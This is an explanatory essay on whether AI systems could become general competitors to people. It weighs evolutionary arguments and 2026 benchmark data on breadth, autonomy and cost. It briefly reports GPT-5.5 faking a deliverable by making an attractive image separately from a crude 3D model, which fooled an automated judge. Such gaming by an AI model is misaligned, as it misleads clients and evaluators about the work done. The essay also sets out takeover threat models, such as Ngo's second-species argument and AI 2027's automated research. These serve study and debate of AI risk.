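# Could AI systems become general competitors to people? The argument from the slow evolution of minds

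## The question, and two opposite arguments from evolution

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems write software, translate documents and play chess, and they do some of these tasks better than most people. Whether they could become general competitors to people is a separate question. A general competitor is a system that can do most of what people do, without close direction and cheaply enough to replace them, so that it can gain at their expense. Even an excellent chess program is not a general competitor, but a system that could run a firm, carry out research and find its own next project would come close.

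The answer affects how much danger to expect from AI. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's systems, said in 2023 that it was conceivable that "humanity is just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence". An essay on Oxford University Press's blog starts from this remark and asks whether AI could take over from people. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) listed the end of the human race among the possible results of machines more intelligent than people, alongside cures for all known diseases and an end to poverty. If such machines are impossible or centuries away, so are those outcomes, and the nearer worry is what people do with AI as a tool. Some dangers may still arise without a full rival to people. *AI Risk Skepticism, A Comprehensive Survey* (2023) notes that a system may not need human-like traits to be a risk.

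Two arguments about whether AI systems could become general competitors to people draw opposite conclusions from the evolution of human minds. Some people argue that engineers will not soon build the equal of human minds, because these took hundreds of millions of years to evolve and did so only once. Others reply that natural selection produced human minds without planning, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to build their equal faster.

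### Natural selection, and how engineers make an agent

Through natural selection, inherited traits that help organisms reproduce become more common over the generations. Small advantages take a long time to spread. In the simplest mathematical model, a variant that gives its carriers 1% more offspring multiplies its odds against the alternative by 1.01 each generation. It needs about 1,400 generations to go from 0.1% of a population to 99.9%. At 25 years per generation, that is about 35,000 years for a single change. New variants arise by random mutation, and selection favours a variant only if it helps its carriers reproduce at the time, regardless of what it might make possible a million years later.

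Engineers make a language model, the kind of AI system at the centre of the current debate, differently. They start with a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and a very large amount of mostly human-made text, cut into short pieces called tokens. At every position in the text, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token. A training algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next token, calculates how each number in the network contributed to the error, and shifts all the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This stage, called pretraining, runs over trillions of tokens. By the end, the network can continue almost any text plausibly, which takes a good deal of grammar, factual knowledge and reasoning.

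Developers then train the network further on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm makes a response more likely if human raters prefer it or if it passes an automatic check, such as a software test. To turn the model into an agent, they connect it to tools such as a web browser through a program that runs in a loop. The model outputs an instruction, the program carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model outputs its next instruction. An agent can therefore pursue a task over many steps and react to what happens. A person usually sets the task, and sceptics consider this very important.

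### The timeline

The history to which both sides appeal runs as follows, in round figures.

| Event | Years ago |
|---|---|
| Earth forms | 4.5 billion |
| First life | at least 3.5 billion |
| Complex cells (cells with a nucleus) | at least 1.6 billion |
| First animals | 600 million or more |
| Cambrian explosion, a burst of new animal forms | 540 million |
| First primates | roughly 60 million |
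| Human and chimpanzee lineages split | 6 to 8 million |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 |
| Writing | a little over 5,000 |

The older dates are uncertain, and new fossils may push them back. The starting point matters more to the argument, because it changes what "slowly" means. Human minds took about 3.5 billion years to evolve counting from the first life, some 540 million from the Cambrian, and 6 to 8 million from the last ancestor that people share with chimpanzees. That last period is only about 0.2% of the history of life. Selection also did not favour intelligence all that time. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, points out that lineages such as cyanobacteria and horseshoe crabs have lasted for hundreds of millions of years or more without anything like general intelligence.

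### The slow-evolution argument

In numbered steps, the sceptical argument is this:

1. A general competitor needs creative initiative, and perhaps consciousness.
2. In animals these arose slowly, and they reached the human level only once.
3. What arose slowly and rarely is hard to produce.
4. What was hard for evolution to produce is hard for engineers to produce.

So general competitors to people are not near.

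Creative initiative here means starting something new and worthwhile without being prompted, including choosing the goal. Consciousness means phenomenal consciousness. A creature is conscious in this sense if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that creature.

The four steps reconstruct the argument from claims that writers have published separately, often to support other conclusions. One of the fuller versions is an essay that the computer scientist Edward Lee published in September 2017 on Plato and the Nerd, the website of his book of the same name. Lee names two disadvantages of machines. The first is that they are digital and computational while brains may not be, but he sets this aside because he thinks nobody can settle whether human thought uses the difference. The second is that human cognition "has evolved over millions of years". He agrees with the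 biologist Richard Dawkins that evolution can produce more sophisticated designs than any intelligence planning from the top down, so he considers software planned that way unlikely to match evolved systems.

That adds a condition to premise 4, and Lee thinks the condition mostly isn't met. Programmers copy, recombine and abandon code, much as boatbuilders copy the boats that come back from the sea, so he thinks software evolves along with human culture. He calls the disadvantage "real, but probably temporary".

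Other writers apply the same history to consciousness. In the essay *Evolution*, Hauser (2023), an economist at the University of Exeter, contrasts the millions of years behind human consciousness with the few decades behind AI. He concludes that AI "cannot fast-track to achieving consciousness without some trade-offs", by which he means learning to live with scarce resources and making sacrifices for others. He proposes that AI systems should have to earn their computing time. But Hauser's subject is when society should treat an AI system as conscious. A system could fall short of his standard and still do most people's jobs, unless premise 1 is true and the work requires consciousness. Hauser does not connect consciousness to ability, but an opinion piece in the South China Morning Post, *The edge humans have over AI?*, does. Its writer holds that people have a consciousness "that leads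 to independent and creative thinking" and that machines cannot acquire it.

*Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, has an imaginary sceptic about flying machines state premise 4 bluntly. The sceptic objects that evolution took billions of generations of billions of individuals to produce birds, so there is no reason to expect engineers to be quick, and they might have to breed flying machines by trial and error. The sceptic turned out to be wrong. This one case shows that premise 4 is not a general law, though it can't show that minds are like wings.

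### Never, or not soon

People tend to conflate the conclusion that engineers will never build a general competitor with the weaker conclusion that they will not build one soon. Premises 3 and 4 are about difficulty, which supports at most the weaker conclusion. The stronger one also requires the claim that engineering could never produce some necessary ingredient.

Stewart (2024) argues in *The human biological advantage over AI* that emotion, and the ethical understanding he thinks depends on it, require a central nervous system. Such a system is the product of more than 3 billion years of evolution, and he says it "must be grown" and cannot be manufactured or simulated. But he grants that AI systems may become more capable than people on almost every measure. If he is right, machines will never have feelings or provide moral leadership, but they could still take someone's place at work,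 so his argument doesn't support the strong conclusion about general competitors.

The weak conclusion is also incomplete, because "not soon" needs a number of years. We can't tell from the fossil record whether 540 million years of animal evolution corresponds to ten years of engineering or five hundred.

Human minds took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, but each one takes about twenty years to grow, and confusing these two processes is a related mistake. Turing (1950), in the paper that proposed the imitation game as a test of machine intelligence, attributed an adult mind to its state at birth, its education and its other experience. Evolution directly shaped only the state at birth. Turing hoped that a child's brain contained so little mechanism that engineers could program something like it, and he assumed that teaching the result would take about as much work as teaching a human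 child. If he was right, engineers would have to copy rather little of what evolution produced. If a newborn's brain already holds a great deal of evolved structure, most of the difficulty lies in reproducing that structure, and twenty years of schooling is a misleading measure of the task.

### The feasibility argument

The roboticist Hans Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, made the optimistic argument that if something has evolved, designing an equally good one "is not an impossibly difficult task". The number of possible designs grows exponentially with the number of parts, so a device that depends on thirty yes-or-no choices has about a billion versions. But if a designer can separately settle the choices in three sub-assemblies of ten, each has only 1,024 versions, and the whole search takes about 3,000 trials, plus a few more to fit the pieces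 together. Evolution also worked in stages, from molecules to cells to organs to animals, and Moravec thought it faced the same limits as human technology.

Moravec compared AI to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it, and within a few decades of the first successes aircraft had far surpassed them. He thought AI was held back by a lack of processing power, as early aircraft had been by engines with too little power for their weight. He estimated that existing computers were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow, thought engineers could close the gap in ten years, and suggested that machines might equal people by the next decade.

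They did not. The failed date doesn't refute the claim of possibility, but it shows how little can be inferred from that claim about timing. An early reader had already objected to the emphasis on power. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), written about a related paper, includes the doubt that the ideas then current in AI would reach human level even with a billion times the processing power. The staged search also has a weak point, because it takes little effort only if the designer can tell a good sub-assembly from a bad one before the whole thing works.

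Chalmers gave the argument its standard philosophical form:

- Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
- If evolution did that, people can produce human-level AI before long.
- So, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead. Chalmers supports the second step by noting that evolution works without forethought, so people, who have some, should be much faster. He acknowledges that a critic could say evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complex for anybody to duplicate. The second objection is close to the slow-evolution argument. To meet such critics, he adds to both premises that evolution did its work "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This makes the second step more plausible, but it moves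 the dispute about luck to the first.

He measures intelligence wholly by behaviour, so his conclusion would hold even if the machines had no experiences. He defines "before long" as within centuries. In 2010 he said that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Someone who accepts the weak conclusion of the slow-evolution argument could agree with all of this. The two arguments conflict only when both sides give dates, or when the sceptic says that human-level AI will never arrive.

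The time a search takes depends on both how rare the solutions are and how fast the searcher works, so the total time alone isn't enough to tell which made the search long. Sceptics take the hundreds of millions of years as a sign that solutions are rare, while Chalmers takes them as a sign that the searcher was slow.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two versions of the optimistic reading. In the first, evolution's success shows that the problem is not extremely difficult, so engineers will solve it by some method. Shulman and Bostrom note that this version needs independent grounds for confidence in engineers' ingenuity. In the second, engineers rerun natural selection on fast computers, and the question is how much computation that would take. Both versions assume that intelligence was not very hard to evolve. People cannot infer this from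 their existence alone, because any observers will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however hard that was.

### Butler and Turing

The dispute predates the computer and appears in Samuel Butler's satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). In a treatise called *The Book of the Machines*, a fictional scholar argues that machines are developing far faster than animals did. If conscious beings have existed for some twenty million years, he asks, and machines have advanced so much in the last thousand, what might machines become in another twenty million? He adds that people should take no comfort from machines having little consciousness now, since a mollusc doesn't have much either. And if people descend from things that had no consciousness, he sees nothing improbable in conscious machines descending from the unconscious machines of his day. He wants the most advanced machines destroyed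 while people can still do it.

The scholar is a character in a satire, so his alarm is not necessarily Butler's. But Butler had been thinking about the idea since at least June 1863, when he published "Darwin among the Machines" in a New Zealand newspaper, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species*. Modern dates make the contrast starker, since animals have had far longer than twenty million years. Still, the scholar assumes that machines were advancing towards minds. His own example of progress is the watch, which became smaller and finer than the clock without coming any closer to initiative.

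Turing gave a reason, not based on extrapolation, to expect machine intelligence to develop faster than minds evolved. He proposed that an engineer build a simple "child machine", teach it, see how well it learned, then alter it and try again. He compared the machine's structure to hereditary material, changes in it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped this would be "more expeditious than evolution", because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage and an intelligent experimenter can measure it sooner. The experimenter can also trace a weakness to its cause and choose a change likely to fix it, whereas evolution depends on chance mutations. Turing hoped that machines would eventually "compete with men in all purely intellectual fields", though he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views.

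Each premise of the slow-evolution argument can fail separately. Premise 1 depends on what a general competitor would be, what creative initiative is, and whether initiative requires consciousness. The next three sections cover these questions, and the date at which consciousness evolved also bears on premise 2. The section after them covers the rest of premise 2, whether human-level intelligence was slow and rare to evolve. The section on late arrival covers premise 3. Three sections then cover premise 4: whether engineers must repeat evolution's work, whether older abilities are harder to build (in 1978 Moravec already found seeing and common sense harder to automate than algebra), and whether AI can inherit what evolution and culture have produced. The last section before the conclusion covers whether a capable AI system would compete with people at all, since it might not even if all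 four premises fail.

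## What a general competitor to people would be, and how near AI systems are

To count as a general competitor, a system must meet four conditions: breadth, autonomy, low cost, and rivalry. Rivalry means that people lose when the system gains.

Breadth means doing most of what people do, and "most" can refer to tasks, hours or wages. A system that works only through a computer can't lay bricks or lift a patient. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that 37% of jobs in the United States could be done entirely from home, and that these jobs paid 46% of all wages. So a system that could do all of these jobs perfectly would fall short of "most" by either measure, but it would still compete with a very large number of people.

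Autonomy comes in degrees. Some agents need correcting every few minutes, while better ones can take a written brief and return finished work. An agent with creative initiative would also decide what work is worth doing.

The cost has to include failures and checking. Suppose an agent costs $10 per attempt and succeeds half the time, and a person spends $15 worth of time checking each attempt. Then an acceptable piece of work costs $50 on average.

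### Chess engines, tools and AGI

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, was too narrow a rival to count as a general competitor to people. Even within chess the rivalry was limited, because audiences still pay to watch people play, although cheap programs now beat every human player.

Other systems complement workers by making an hour of their work more valuable. The same system can complement one person and compete with another. For example, translation software lets a doctor treat patients whose language she doesn't speak, but it takes work from the interpreter she would otherwise have called.

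Most definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) cover breadth but not cost or rivalry. In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed grading AI systems on two scales, performance and generality. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes their definitions: performance is how a system compares with people on a given task, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Performance has six levels, from no AI to superhuman. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) includes part of their table, which lists Deep Blue as a narrow system at the "virtuoso" level, equal to at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

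According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Morris and colleagues also held that an AGI need not be conscious or in actual use. A system could therefore meet their definition even if it cost too much for anyone to use. *Defining AI Agents* also reports that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected in 2025 that the scheme treats generality as all or nothing, and that they proposed five levels of generality instead.

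In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their test covers ten abilities, each worth 10% of the score, from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of statistical work on mental tests. This is stricter in one way than the definition of a general competitor, because an AI system with a poor memory fails the test but could still replace an office worker if it kept good notes.

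### Overlapping niches

In ecology, two species compete when one gains at the other's expense, and how strongly they compete depends on how much their niches overlap. A species' niche is the set of resources and conditions it lives on. In the 1930s the Russian biologist Georgy Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in the same tubes on the same food, and one species drove the other out. When he paired one of the original two with a third species that fed mainly at the bottom of the tube, both survived.

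The standard model gives each species a carrying capacity K, the population its environment can support when the other species is absent. The overlap between the species, α, is the harm that one member of the other species does relative to one more member of the same species. It is 0 if the two share nothing and 1 if they are interchangeable. If α is the same in both directions, the species coexist as long as the ratio of their carrying capacities stays between α and 1/α. To exclude the other, a species needs more than twice its carrying capacity when α is 0.5, but 6% more is enough when α is 0.95.

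A system that could do most jobs would compete with people for nearly all the work they earn money from, unlike a chess engine, which competes with them for almost none. Even a small cost advantage would then matter a great deal. But calling the system itself a competitor is imprecise, because AI systems have owners. If a firm replaces its staff with AI, its shareholders receive the gains, so the displaced staff may be competing with other people who own machines.

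### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists often answer fears about automation by pointing out that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. This principle, called comparative advantage, is correct but guarantees less than people tend to assume.

Suppose an AI system writes 100 letters in an hour of computing that costs $4, and a person writes 50 equally good letters an hour. A letter from the AI system costs 4 cents. Nobody who can buy at that price will pay a person more, so letter-writing can't pay the person more than 50 × $0.04 = $2 an hour. In general, if an hour of computing costs *c*, and the person produces *h* units in an hour while the AI system produces *a*, the most the task can pay is

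*w* = *c* × *h*/*a*

The person can choose the task for which this ceiling is highest. That is what having a comparative advantage amounts to here.

Trade helps people most when computing is scarce. Suppose an hour of computing can produce either 100 letters or 10 engineering drawings, while an hour of a person's work can produce either 50 letters or one drawing. The AI system is better at both, but in the time it takes to make one drawing, it could write only 10 letters, while the person could write 50. Total output is therefore greatest if the AI system draws and the person writes. If the supply of computing is fixed and drawings sell for $4, an hour of computing earns $40. Its owner won't use it to write letters for less than 40 cents each, so the person can earn nearly $20 an hour by writing them for slightly less.

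If computing firms can add as many hours as they like at a cost of $4 each, competition pushes the price of an hour down to $4, a drawing falls to 40 cents, and the person again earns $2. The person still has a comparative advantage in letters, and both sides still gain by trading, but the person may no longer earn enough to pay the rent. Horses likewise still had a comparative advantage in some kinds of hauling after tractors arrived, but the work no longer covered the cost of their feed.

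Cheap copying has this effect only if the AI system can do nearly everything. If it can't do a task at all, *a* is zero and there is no ceiling, and people who do that task may earn more as everything used alongside it gets cheaper. The same goes for work that customers want a person to do. A low money wage also buys more when AI has made most goods cheap, though land and energy may stay expensive because data centres need them too. New kinds of work may also appear. In the newsletter *Import AI 464*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) compares how fast AI's capabilities expand with how fast people's comparative advantage expands. Which expands faster is an empirical question.

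### The second-species argument

People could lose control of their future as well as their wages. In *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo set out what he called the second species argument. Its premises are that people will build AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, that these systems will be autonomous agents pursuing large-scale goals, and that those goals will conflict with what people want. Its conclusion is that the systems will end up in control of humanity's future.

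The computer scientist Stuart Russell made a similar comparison, the gorilla problem, in *Human Compatible* (2019). The ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the lineage that led to people, and the survival of gorillas now depends on what people decide. The niches overlapped because people wanted the forest for farms and timber, and people didn't need to hate gorillas for this to happen.

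People, though, design AI systems and can test them before release, which gorillas could not do with people. The history also suggests that intelligence alone did not make people a threat to gorillas. *Homo sapiens* was no great threat to them for most of its history, and became one when it had guns, chainsaws and large populations.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people owe their power to technology rather than to their brains, which have changed little since prehistory, and that AI will add to that power as earlier technologies did. They expect its effects to take decades. Factories took about that long to benefit from electricity because owners had to rebuild them around the electric motor. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect firms to keep AI systems under control for commercial reasons, so that more and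 more jobs will consist of supervising those systems.

Their case depends heavily on slow adoption, so it is weakest where inventions are put to use quickly. The clearest example is AI research, since AI companies can use a new model on the day they finish training it. Measurements of how much of that research AI systems can do alone are therefore relevant to this dispute as well as to autonomy. The section on competition discusses whether AI systems would have conflicting goals.

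### Breadth in 2026

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, call AI systems "jagged" because they match experts on many hard tasks but fail at some that most people find simple. Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as their standard, and the systems that researchers tested in 2025 fell short of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) lists long-term memory among those systems' most serious deficits. Newer models may do better, but to meet the standard, an AI system has to match people across the full range of abilities.

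AI's progress has varied less from task to task than its ability has. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers judge AI output on more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, and collected over 60,000 judgments. They found gradual improvement across all kinds of work studied, with little sign of sudden jumps in particular ones. They included only text-based tasks that a language model could attempt, so their results don't cover work that AI can't do at all.

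The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index is useful for measuring how fast models improve, but no value on its scale corresponds to a person, so it can't show how far models are from matching people.

Paid work is a more direct test. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tested agents on real freelance projects, from architecture and animation to data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the test has 240 projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of professional work. Scale AI puts the median project at about 11.5 hours of work, worth $200. Each agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with what the paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on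 which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8% by July 2026, though the professional still did better on about five projects in six. In one failure, GPT-5.5 was asked for a 3D model of a bathroom and realistic pictures of it, but it built a crude model and made the attractive picture separately with an image generator. An automated judge that the test's developers had tuned on older models overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold, partly because detecting such failures requires opening the files in professional software, which agents do badly.

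No score on this test, however high, would settle whether an AI system is a general competitor to people. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the test's projects are well defined and largely self-contained. A job also includes finding out what the client wants, and somebody had already done that for these projects.

### Autonomy

The best-known measure of autonomy is the time horizon, from the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). METR records how long skilled people take over each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time rises:

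P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*H*)^*β*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *H* is the horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR originally found that horizons doubled every seven months. After METR's 2026 update, the forum post *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at tenfold a year.

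The newest figures are unreliable because METR has too few tasks that the best models fail. With so few failures, almost any high value of *H* fits the data. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and David Rein, one of its researchers, warned that the measurement was "extremely noisy". The next model to take the lead, Claude Mythos Preview, scored around 16 hours, near the limit of what the tasks could measure.

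A success rate of 50% is also low for work that nobody checks. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* makes this objection and adds that the graph covers only software. The horizon can be much shorter at a higher success rate. On an older version of METR's tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The tasks are also tidy. METR acknowledges that a computer can score all of them and that none involves dealing with other agents. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that this and a small, unrepresentative sample of human testers leave the results with very little meaning. That goes too far for comparisons between models, since every model faces the same tasks, but it is a good reason not to read "16 hours" as two days of somebody's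 job.

OpenAI's internal figures support this. In November 2026, its *Research acceleration* estimated how often agents completed the company's researchers' own tasks without help. From March to October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. As Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) notes, OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better models may not account for all of the rise.

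These numbers imply much shorter horizons than METR's. Fitting a METR-style curve to the two October figures gives 50% success on tasks of a little over two hours and 80% on tasks of about a quarter of an hour. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* similarly finds 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting in the agents' favour for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that estimates based on test scores are more than thirty times too long. Part of the gap comes from how task time is measured, since a researcher who knows the code may finish in an hour what takes one of METR's testers a day.

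The time a task takes a person may be the wrong measure of its difficulty for AI agents. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success did not fall as projects got longer. Agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would take a person hours, but they failed to transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly.

People also still choose what to work on. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI added that people set its priorities and judge which ideas to pursue. For GPT-6 Astra, released that month, the pretraining researchers credited every central idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described working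 out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Infobae also reports that post-training and safety monitoring researchers still credited people with all the ideas they named. Staff complained that agents lack "research taste", but one interviewee had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

An AI system can speed up research without being autonomous. METR examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October 2026 and published its findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto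 freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty, and that its overall range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3. The gains came mainly from AI assisting researchers, though there were some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more.

Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions as a way to avoid giving others a roadmap. In the same statement, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he also gave METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Naam cites an analysis in which the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to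 faster growth in spending and other inputs. METR was confident that training compute had not grown faster, but other kinds of spending may have.

Staff estimates are even weaker evidence. Anthropic employees told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which is hard to reconcile with a company moving twice as fast. Workers may well be poor judges of how much AI helps them. Respondents to a METR survey (2026) estimated on average that AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew of earlier studies in which people had overestimated the benefit, gave the lowest estimates.

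### Cost

The Remote Labor Index gives a rough idea of cost, because the developers capped the model fees for each project. Dividing the cap by the success rate gives the maximum fees per accepted project, counting failed attempts but not the cost of checking the work.

| Model | Automation rate | Cap per project | Highest possible cost per accepted project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $50 | about $800 |
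| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $50 | about $600 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | about $950 |

The projects were worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Agents often stopped before reaching the cap, so actual costs were lower. Even so, a client who gave every project to an agent might not have saved money, though a client who knew in advance which projects the agent could do would have saved a lot.

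METR has compared costs more carefully on one research problem, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. It estimated that people spend about $2,500 worth of time on each 1% gain in speed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record. The "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which AI and people do equally well, with AI doing better below it and people above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* gives estimates from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. The best of these agents were therefore already competitive on small budgets, though people were still cheaper on large ones.

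Even so, OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. In October 2026 the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices. When researchers were asked how much of their team they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40%. They thought a smaller team with agents would get more done than the full team without them. The question was hypothetical, but the answer is hard to reconcile with the idea that agents only complement people.

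### How far forecasters disagree

Some of the disagreement about dates comes from differing definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report whose text language models mostly drafted and people checked, describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. That 69-year gap is odd if the two questions mean nearly the same thing. Changing the wording of a single question also shifted answers by ten to fifteen years. By early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing power gave central estimates in the 2030s, and some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. Sarma and colleagues found that even people with the same training, definitions and data reached very different conclusions.

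The sharpest dispute in late 2026 is over *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* interprets METR's findings at Anthropic as several months ahead of the scenario, and says that a naive extrapolation puts fully automated AI research less than a year away. Naam compares the scenario with the companies' data on everyday tasks and finds that it overestimated the length of tasks AI can do by a factor of more than 100.

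Zvi and Naam can both be right about the present because they measure different things. Zvi compares how fast models improve, while Naam looks at how long a task agents can finish reliably. Zvi's extrapolation holds only if assistance that doubles the speed of a human-led company turns into agents that can run the research themselves. Naam's scepticism depends on agents remaining unreliable at long, untidy tasks, but at OpenAI the success rate on tasks of four to eight hours nearly tripled in seven months.

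## What creative initiative is, in animals and in AI systems

People choose what AI agents work on, even at the companies that use them most. Under premise 1 of the slow-evolution argument, this means the agents are not general competitors, because a general competitor must start something new and worthwhile without being prompted. That takes both creativity and initiative, and an animal or a machine can have either without the other.

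### What counts as creative

Psychologists usually count a product as creative if it is both new and valuable, which rules out a page of random letters and a copy of a good recipe. The philosopher Margaret Boden, in *The Creative Mind* (1990), distinguished ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new in history. A pupil who works out a proof of Pythagoras's theorem by herself is creative in the first sense, though people have known proofs for over two thousand years. It is often hard to tell which kind of novelty a language model's output has, since an idea that surprises the user may appear somewhere in the training text.

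Boden also described three ways of reaching a new idea:

- Combining joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as poets do when they invent a metaphor.
- Exploring finds new possibilities within accepted rules. A chess player who discovers a strong new opening move is exploring.
- Transforming changes the rules, so that people can think of things they could not have thought of before. Chemists pictured the carbon atoms in organic molecules as open chains until August Kekulé proposed in 1865 that those in benzene form a ring.

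People who doubt that machines can be creative usually have transforming in mind. In *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems* (2006), the computer scientist Geraint Wiggins made transforming look less mysterious by describing a creative system in three parts: rules R that pick out acceptable ideas, a strategy T for moving from one idea to the next, and a measure E of how good an idea is. Exploring means using T to look for ideas that satisfy R and score well on E. Transforming means changing R or T. A system can do this by searching among possible rules, so transforming is exploring at a higher level.

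Searching for new rules may be much harder than searching for ideas within existing ones, because the system has to judge each set of rules by all the ideas it would allow, and the old way of judging ideas may no longer apply. Chemists could test Kekulé's ring structure for benzene against known reactions, but listeners had no such test when some composers gave up musical keys in the early twentieth century, and many of them hated the result.

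### Four levels of initiative

Initiative comes in degrees, depending on how much somebody else has already decided.

| Level | What the person or system decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | What to reply | A librarian tells a visitor where a book is |
| Choosing means | How to reach a goal that someone else has set | A taxi driver picks a route |
| Choosing subgoals | Which intermediate results to aim for | A builder hired to renovate a house decides to repair the roof first |
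| Choosing the goal | What is worth doing at all | A biologist drops her project for a question nobody has asked her to study |

A chatbot mostly responds to messages, while an agent chooses how to reach a goal and often chooses subgoals too. For example, an agent told to make a program faster may start by measuring where the program spends its time.

Creativity can occur without much initiative. VICE's *Scientists Taught an AI to 'Evolve' Robots* describes an experiment at Northwestern University in which researchers simulated thousands of machines built from simple parts, kept those that moved best, varied them and repeated the process. The team then built some of the resulting robots, which looked like nothing an engineer would draw but could right themselves and keep moving after losing limbs. The designs were new, but the researchers had chosen the goal of movement. A cat that sets off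 at night to hunt shows initiative without much creativity, since nobody gave it the goal but it hunts the way cats always have.

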